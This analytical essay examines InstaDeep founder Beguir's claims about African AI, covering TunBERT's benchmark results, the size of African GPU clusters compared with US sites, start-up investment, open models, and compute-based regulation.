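Language is a stronger example for Beguir, because Tunisian developers know Tunisian dialect better than engineers in California do. The dialect differs from standard Arabic in vocabulary and grammar and has no agreed spelling. In *TunBERT*, Messaoudi, Haddad and colleagues (2021) trained what they describe as the dialect's first language model of its kind. The researchers came from InstaDeep and another company, iCompass.

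TunBERT is a version of BERT, a type of language model Google introduced in 2018. BERT models can label a comment as positive or negative, or find the answer to a question in a passage, but they don't write replies as a chatbot does. TunBERT learned by guessing the 15% of words hidden in its training text and by judging whether one sentence really followed another.

Few books or reference works exist in Tunisian dialect, so the team collected half a million sentences from social media, blogs and other websites, which came to only 67.2 megabytes of text. AraBERT, an Arabic model, was trained on about 350 times as much: 24 gigabytes, mostly news in standard Arabic. Training TunBERT took about five days on four GPUs.

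The team compared the Tunisian model with AraBERT and with mBERT, which Google had trained on 104 languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the questions, only exact matches count as correct. Before answering them, all three models were trained further on questions in standard Arabic.

| Task | TunBERT | AraBERT | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative: Facebook comments about television | 97.0 | 95.6 | 92.2 |
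| Positive or negative: tweets about elections | 81.2 | 79.1 | 58.5 |
| Tunisian or another Arabic dialect | 87.5 | 79.6 | 75.2 |
| Tunisian or Algerian | 93.3 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| Questions about the Tunisian constitution | 27.7 | 24.1 | 29.1 |

TunBERT's clearest success is distinguishing Tunisian from Algerian, a closely related dialect. Its lead in distinguishing Tunisian from all other dialects is harder to interpret. The team added Facebook comments to a collection of tweets to get enough Tunisian examples, so a model could get some answers right by recognising which texts came from Facebook.

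The other results do not all support the paper's conclusion that TunBERT performed best on every task. An older system, Tw-StAR, scored 88.2% on the election tweets. Before the extra training in standard Arabic, TunBERT answered only about 2% of the questions exactly, compared with 26% for AraBERT. After that training, it still trailed mBERT, but only by about two questions.

mBERT's result on the election tweets is good evidence for Beguir's claim about bias. Its accuracy and F1 score are exactly what a program would get by calling every tweet negative. A model that nominally covered Arabic had learned nothing useful about how Tunisians expressed political opinions, and a Tunisian team with very little data did much better.

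The same project shows that local developers can leave people out too. Many Tunisians write their dialect online in Latin letters and numerals, but the team kept only text in Arabic script and planned to add the Latin version later. The researchers also did not test whether TunBERT had picked up prejudices against women, migrants or anyone else from social media, so its scores support Beguir only on one kind of bias, where a model works badly for a group.

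These comparisons also predate ChatGPT. Today's general models learn from far more text than mBERT did, and they can both classify text in Tunisian dialect and converse in it. They may still be weaker in the dialect than in standard Arabic or French, because there is less of it to learn from. But TunBERT's lead over mBERT is no reason to expect it to beat today's models, and it would be sensible for a Tunisian company that wants to sort customer complaints to try a general model first.

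### Customers, competitors and ownership

InstaDeep did not try to support itself with either project, so neither is a good test of the commercial claim. Khiri reports that the company claimed in 2024 to be profitable, with sales of more than €10 million, and its customers included the German railway and Frankfurt airport. Beguir told TechCrunch that he was proud of avoiding simpler work such as text generation. He acknowledged to Thomas that his teams' joint projects do not always have a commercial use.

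Locust forecasts would be hard to sell because everyone in a region benefits when a control team destroys a swarm, whether or not they paid for the warning, and the farmers with the most to lose have little money. Governments and aid agencies usually pay for such services and provide them for free. InstaDeep also gave TunBERT away. Beguir told Jackson that this was to encourage innovation in Tunisia, but it is unclear whether a company could support itself by selling Tunisian language software.

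Locusts devastate crops in Arabia, Pakistan and India as well as in Africa, and Google helped with InstaDeep's first locust paper, although Endeavor calls locust forecasting "a uniquely African challenge" that most Western AI companies would probably not consider. Other foreign help included Prithvi, which came from the United States, and Nvidia's code, which the TunBERT team used. Ibrahim Salihu Yusuf, who led the locust research, had learned machine learning in an African master's programme on a scholarship from Google and Meta. He still chose an African problem and made real progress on it, and he has said that Africans should "take ownership of key technologies".

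Foreign AI companies have become much more interested in African public services since Beguir made his argument. TechAfrica News' *Rwanda and Anthropic Seal First Africa-Wide Government MOU on Multi-Sector AI Deployment* (2026) reported in February that Rwanda had signed an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to the technology site Techsoma, the agreement covers work on malaria, cervical cancer and maternal deaths. A learning assistant that runs on Claude is already used in eight African countries. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have a $50 million health project that aims to reach 1,000 African clinics by 2028.

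These agreements make it risky for an African start-up to rely on the largest companies ignoring its market. The start-up would be safer with something those companies cannot easily get, such as a hospital's trust or records that nobody else holds. The agreements do not prove that the products work well, and the foreign companies still need people who know the schools and clinics.

That is why Beguir's point about data ownership matters commercially, but his company's two projects do little to support it. The locust team used sightings published by the FAO and images from American and European satellites, and InstaGeo users need a NASA account to download images. TunBERT was trained on posts by Tunisians, many of them on foreign platforms. InstaDeep could do this work cheaply because so much of the data was open to everyone, including its competitors.

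## Computing power, investment and regulation

InstaDeep tuned its locust model on one GPU and trained TunBERT on four. Beguir thinks competing to build the largest models takes vastly more GPUs. "It's literally almost only a question of scale," he told Sifted in January 2025. He expected that within five years the winners would combine talent with access to 1 million or even 10 million GPUs.

He asked whether Europe would have clusters, groups of GPUs that work together on one job, that could train the biggest models in the world, or whether all of that training would happen in the United States. He did not mention Africa, so applying his question there is an inference, but it seems fair because training a large model takes as many chips in Africa as in Europe.

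### African clusters and the largest ones

A single site can now have roughly one million GPUs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies data centres through satellite images and permits, measures their size in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same compute. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000. The size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI expects a Meta site to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. A company with several sites could plausibly have ten million by 2030.

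Africa's best-documented AI cluster is in Cape Town and belongs to Cassava Technologies, a telecoms and data-centre group. In June, TOP500 (2026) ranked it 36th among the world's fastest supercomputers and listed it as having 285,696 cores. If each server has eight H200 GPUs with 132 cores each and two CPUs with 48 cores each, a server has 8 × 132 + 2 × 48 = 1,152 cores. The cluster then has 285,696 ÷ 1,152 = 248 servers and an estimated 1,984 GPUs. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory.

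In August 2026 four companies began installing more than 400 newer B300 chips elsewhere in South Africa, according to Tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026). They call the result Africa's most powerful AI cloud, which is doubtful. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) imply that a B300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the cluster would have about half the computing power of Cassava's.

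The table compares these clusters with Kyber, InstaDeep's own. Its last column estimates how long each would need to train a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of text. That is about the size of the largest Llama 3 model that Meta released in April 2024. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, or 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The estimates assume that half of this speed is usable, as InstaDeep achieved with a smaller model, according to BioNTech's *AI Day* (2024).

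| Cluster | Location | H100 equivalents | Time to train the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis | 1,475,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | 1,019,000 | 3.4 hours |
| Cassava | Cape Town | about 2,000 | 2.4 months |
| Stratos Lab and partners (being installed) | South Africa | about 1,000 | 5 months |
| Kyber | Near Paris | 224 | 21 months |

The training times for the American sites are underestimates, because nobody could divide one run so evenly among a million chips. Even so, the gap is large enough that no African cluster comes close to meeting Beguir's test. Cassava's cluster could still train a respectable 2024-generation model in a few months if it were used for nothing else.

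Figures for the whole continent are less reliable. The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap* (2026) puts Africa's share of global AI compute at roughly 0.2%. Epoch AI's 99 sites probably hold at least 12 million H100 equivalents, so a 0.2% share would be about 25,000, around eight times as many as the two South African clusters have combined. Either many smaller or private installations make up the difference, or the estimate is too high.

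African data centres of every kind have a combined active capacity of 360 megawatts, according to an industry study that ITWeb reported in 2026. The Colossus 2 data centre alone draws 1,246 megawatts. If developers finished everything under construction or planned in Africa, the continent would have 1,254 megawatts.

Some of the plans are large. Strive Masiyiwa, Cassava's founder, said in November 2025 that the company had bought 12,000 GPUs for five African sites, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. Six months later, the head of its South African business told ITWeb that 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs was an "aspiration" that would depend on demand and investment. Developing Telecoms' *Nexus to build US$1.2 billion AI factory in Morocco* (2026) reports that Nexus Core Systems has signed a memorandum to build a $1.29 billion AI data centre in the country. The memorandum does not oblige anyone to complete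 the project.

### Kyber

InstaDeep launched Kyber in October 2024. It has 224 H100 chips and is housed in a data centre in Saint-Denis, just outside Paris. InstaDeep (2024) described it as a "multi-million-pound investment" that increased the company's compute tenfold. BioNTech already owned InstaDeep and, according to Creative Collaboration's copy of the TechCrunch interview, was funding even its work outside biotechnology. The money therefore came from within a German group, whichever of the two companies paid.

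Beguir said the location reflected France's strategic importance to InstaDeep, which then had more than 130 engineers and researchers in Paris. The choice makes commercial sense, but it means the best-known African AI company put its supercomputer in Europe once it could afford one. Its staff in Tunis and Cape Town can use the machine remotely, but the electricity bills, maintenance jobs and legal control over the hardware are in France.

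InstaDeep wanted its own cluster to avoid waiting for a cloud company to have chips free, and it expected to save money. According to BioNTech's 2024 slides, Kyber costs half as much as renting the same compute when the cluster is busy 60% of the time. An owner pays nearly the same whether the chips are busy or idle, while a cloud customer pays by the hour, so the two would cost the same at about 30% use. Kyber was busy more than 75% of the time in 2025, according to BioNTech's *Form 6-K* (2025), which implies a saving of about 60%.

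A small African start-up that trains one model a year could not keep a cluster busy even 30% of the time, so it should rent or share one. The University of Cape Town is setting up a shared cluster for African researchers with British and Canadian support (University of Cape Town, *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*, 2026).

Kyber also shows that Beguir's remark about GPUs does not apply to all AI research. It has fewer than 250 GPUs, compared with the million he mentioned, and its total speed had not changed a year after the launch. Yet BioNTech counted six InstaDeep papers in Nature-branded journals in under twelve months, mostly on models of genes and proteins. InstaDeep did not do all of this work on Kyber. Thomas notes that it had arranged in 2022 to use Cambridge-1, Nvidia's supercomputer in Britain, for its genetics models. Still, at the current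 scale of most fields, research of international standard evidently takes hundreds of GPUs, while a million are needed to lead in general-purpose models.

### Money for start-ups and money for data centres

Beguir told Thomas in 2024 that local and international investors wanted to back African start-ups, but that too few projects met the standard of Y Combinator, the Californian start-up programme. A year later he told Sifted that Europe had the expertise but lacked "the financial means to fund infrastructure". It seems odd that Europe would be short of money while Africa lacked only good projects.

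The two statements are consistent when the costs are compared. InstaDeep raised a total of just over $108 million before its sale. By late October 2026, the Abilene site had cost an estimated $23.4 billion, more than 200 times as much, for 764,000 H100 equivalents. Each equivalent therefore cost about $31,000. At that price, a million would cost $31 billion, roughly half of Tunisia's annual economic output, and ten million would cost about $310 billion. Kyber's 224 chips would cost about $7 million, close to what InstaDeep raised in its first large round.

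An investor may therefore be willing to back a good company in Tunis but unable to pay for a frontier data centre. Beguir said that Europe had invested a few hundred million euros and should invest at least ten times more, much of it from private funds. Three billion euros would buy roughly 100,000 H100 equivalents, which is still small by his own test.

The statements are compatible, but the one about Africa could still be false. InstaDeep had trouble interesting investors in its early years and moved to London partly to raise money. According to the notes for *InstaDeep: The African Exit* (2024), a podcast episode in which Africa Health Ventures interviewed Beguir, the vast majority of African investment goes to financial technology. The notes also summarise his advice to founders by remarking that many suffer from "a failure of ambition". Because Beguir did eventually raise $100 million,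 he may underestimate how many good projects investors never considered.

Poor projects can also result from too little money. UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* reports that, of 11,000 members of Zindi, a network of African data scientists, only 5% had the compute they needed for research and innovation. According to ITWeb Brainstorm, 1% had GPUs on their premises and 4% could pay for cloud GPUs, on a budget of about $1,000 a month that bought two hours a day on older chips. Even if those two hours covered four GPUs at once, training TunBERT would have taken two months instead of five days. The other 95% used laptops without GPUs or Google's Colab service. They will struggle to produce a demonstration that impresses a foreign investor, however good their ideas.

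The same chip is also harder for African buyers to afford. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* puts the price of one GPU at 75% of yearly output per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal.

### "10 InstaDeeps in 10 years"

The forecast Beguir gave Khiri runs until April 2034. InstaDeep was sold nine years after it was founded. If other companies grow at the same pace, all ten must have started by about 2025, so the forecast is mostly about companies that already exist.

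Ten companies that each raised as much as InstaDeep would need about $1.1 billion in total. Most start-ups fail, so the full cost would be higher. If another 90 each spent $8 million and closed, the total would be about $1.8 billion over the decade, less than a tenth of what Abilene has cost. Africa might be able to raise that much, particularly if foreign investors provide most of it, as they did for InstaDeep.

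There is less evidence of the companies themselves. In October 2024, six months into the forecast period, TechCrunch still ranked InstaDeep's sale as the largest by an African start-up. Lelapa AI's early funding of $2.5 million is small, but InstaDeep had no outside capital in 2017, and few people would have predicted its success then.

Recent investment has also gone to companies that supply underlying technology to other AI companies. Whitehead (2026), in *Atlantica Ventures Has Backed Four African AI Infrastructure Startups in 18 Months*, reports that none of the four builds models. Such companies could become large and could count as deep tech, but an investor who backs them is avoiding the most expensive part of AI, which is building models.

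It is too early to call the forecast wrong. People may disagree about the result in 2034 because Beguir didn't say who should own a second InstaDeep, or whether it had to match the first in price, staff or scientific work. Selling ten such companies to foreign buyers would fulfil the forecast but leave Africa with few of the locally owned champions he wants.

### Meka and Seck

Kgothatso Meka, founder of the investment firm Tiego Capital, thinks this kind of optimism does harm. In *Africa Is Not Ready for the AI Era*, he describes speakers at a G20 event celebrating Africa's rise from 80 to 2,000 GPUs. He objects that progress matters only relative to the countries shaping AI. Meta deployed about 350,000 H100s in 2024, China has the equivalent of 400,000, and India's national programme grew from 10,000 GPUs to 38,000.

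The comparison with India is the most informative, because India has about as many people as Africa and is also poor by European standards, yet its programme is nineteen times as large. Meta's purchases are relevant only to someone who wants to train frontier models. Meka says that 2,000 GPUs can support only "a handful of meaningful AI projects", but the number depends on the size of the projects. That many GPUs would be enough for eight Kybers, or for 500 simultaneous training runs the size of TunBERT's.

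Meka also points to problems that more chips would not solve. About 600 million Africans have no electricity, only around 40% are online, and many hospitals, courts and schools keep their records on paper. Only 16 of 54 countries have AI policies, and he calls many of these consultants' documents without budgets. The electricity figure is little help in judging whether a data centre in Cape Town can run, since its operator needs one reliable supply, not a national grid that reaches everyone. The paper records are a more serious problem for Beguir because his argument for local companies relies on them having local data.

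Meka wants African countries to develop AI by pooling resources for data centres and, in the meantime, renting compute from foreign providers under strict local rules. He and Beguir both worry that Africa will supply data and buy back the products made from it. They differ mainly in their message, as Meka tries to persuade governments that they are failing, whereas Beguir wants to convince young Africans that they can succeed.

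Babacar Seck, who runs the investment firm Askya, is closer to Beguir in tone. In Semafor's *Why Africa must — and can — build its own AI giants* (2025), he argues that Africans can develop AI on lower budgets to suit their economies. He points out that a senior cloud sales manager in France can cost an employer up to $300,000 a year, several times the cost in most African countries. He also thinks the continent's digital businesses are creating new data, as phone-based banks and lenders already do.

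Seck's argument holds for companies that spend most of their money on staff. A start-up that employs 20 engineers at €20,000 each instead of €80,000 saves €1.2 million a year, enough to buy roughly 45 H100s at Abilene's price, which is more compute than either of InstaDeep's African projects used. For a company that wants a million GPUs, the same saving is negligible in a budget of tens of billions, because Nvidia doesn't charge less where wages are lower. Lower-budget AI is a plan for applications and modest models, but Seck's title implies something larger.

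He also warns that, without such companies, Africa would lose both jobs and tax revenue if AI agents run from abroad replaced its call centres. To prevent this, he wants governments to treat AI as a strategic industry, and he wants large firms, such as telecoms companies with a lot of data, to work with start-ups. Working with large firms would give African start-ups local customers, whereas InstaDeep had to find customers in London.

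### What open models change

A team without a computing cluster can now start from another organisation's published model. Constellation Research's *BioNtech, InstaDeep bet on genAI models to advance R&D, drug discovery* reports that InstaDeep built a laboratory assistant this way, using its own data and Meta's Llama models. If a company with its own supercomputer and hundreds of specialists prefers to adapt a published language model, a ten-person start-up in Lagos has little reason to train one.

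TunBERT's 67.2 megabytes of Tunisian text would come to perhaps 15 million tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, training an existing 70-billion-parameter model on that text once takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 million = 6.3 × 10¹⁸ calculations, a millionth of what training it from nothing takes. One H100 could do that in about three and a half hours. In practice the team would need several chips, which it could rent for an afternoon, because the model and the temporary data from training would not fit in the memory of one.

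Running the finished model is also feasible. Seventy billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 35 gigabytes if the team compresses them to half a byte each, which reduces quality somewhat. Each GPU in Cassava's cluster has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed version would easily fit on one. Cassava also runs an exchange through which African developers can adapt and deploy existing models, according to Onyeagoro (2026), in *Cassava Technologies Launches AI Factory in South Africa, Plans Expansion Across Africa*.

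This makes Beguir's case for African applications much stronger than it was when InstaDeep started, and reduces dependence in one respect. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it after the publisher loses interest, while a customer of an online service can lose access suddenly. But the company cannot make the next version itself, and it needs chips to run the model. Even Cassava, whose technology chief wants African businesses to be "the architects" of technology, buys its chips from Nvidia. Nvidia and Google are among Cassava's shareholders.

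### Open-source AI and oversight

Beguir attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. He also helped the French government organise the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025. He had just been contributing ideas for it at the Élysée, the president's palace, when Sifted met him.

A few months after Bletchley, when governments were debating whether to let companies publish their models freely, Beguir told Thomas he favoured a compromise. He wanted open-source AI to continue because InstaDeep had grown by using others' work and more African projects could succeed the same way. But for models trained "with more computing than everything that's been done in history", he wanted dialogue with regulators and some control, because such models were showing abilities that had recently been science fiction.

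Compute is a practical basis for a rule of this kind because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and only a few companies use very large amounts. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the assumptions in the table, Kyber would need almost three years to perform that many. Such a rule would leave small companies free to work as they liked, which is what Beguir wants.

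A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated, though. Cassava's cluster could cross it in about four months, so an African company could soon face rules that lawmakers wrote with the richest laboratories in mind. Beguir's wording avoids this problem because only a model that exceeds all earlier ones would need control. But a record-breaking model would then escape oversight as soon as someone trained a bigger one, even though the older model had become no safer.

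His compromise also leaves out the hardest case, a company that wants to publish a model trained with unprecedented compute. Nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, so any control has to come before publication. Yet the most capable open models would help African developers most. If regulators hold them back, a start-up in Tunis has to use an older model or pay a foreign company for access. Beguir also has a financial interest in how regulators treat open models, because he is an investor in Mistral, the French company that became known for publishing its models.
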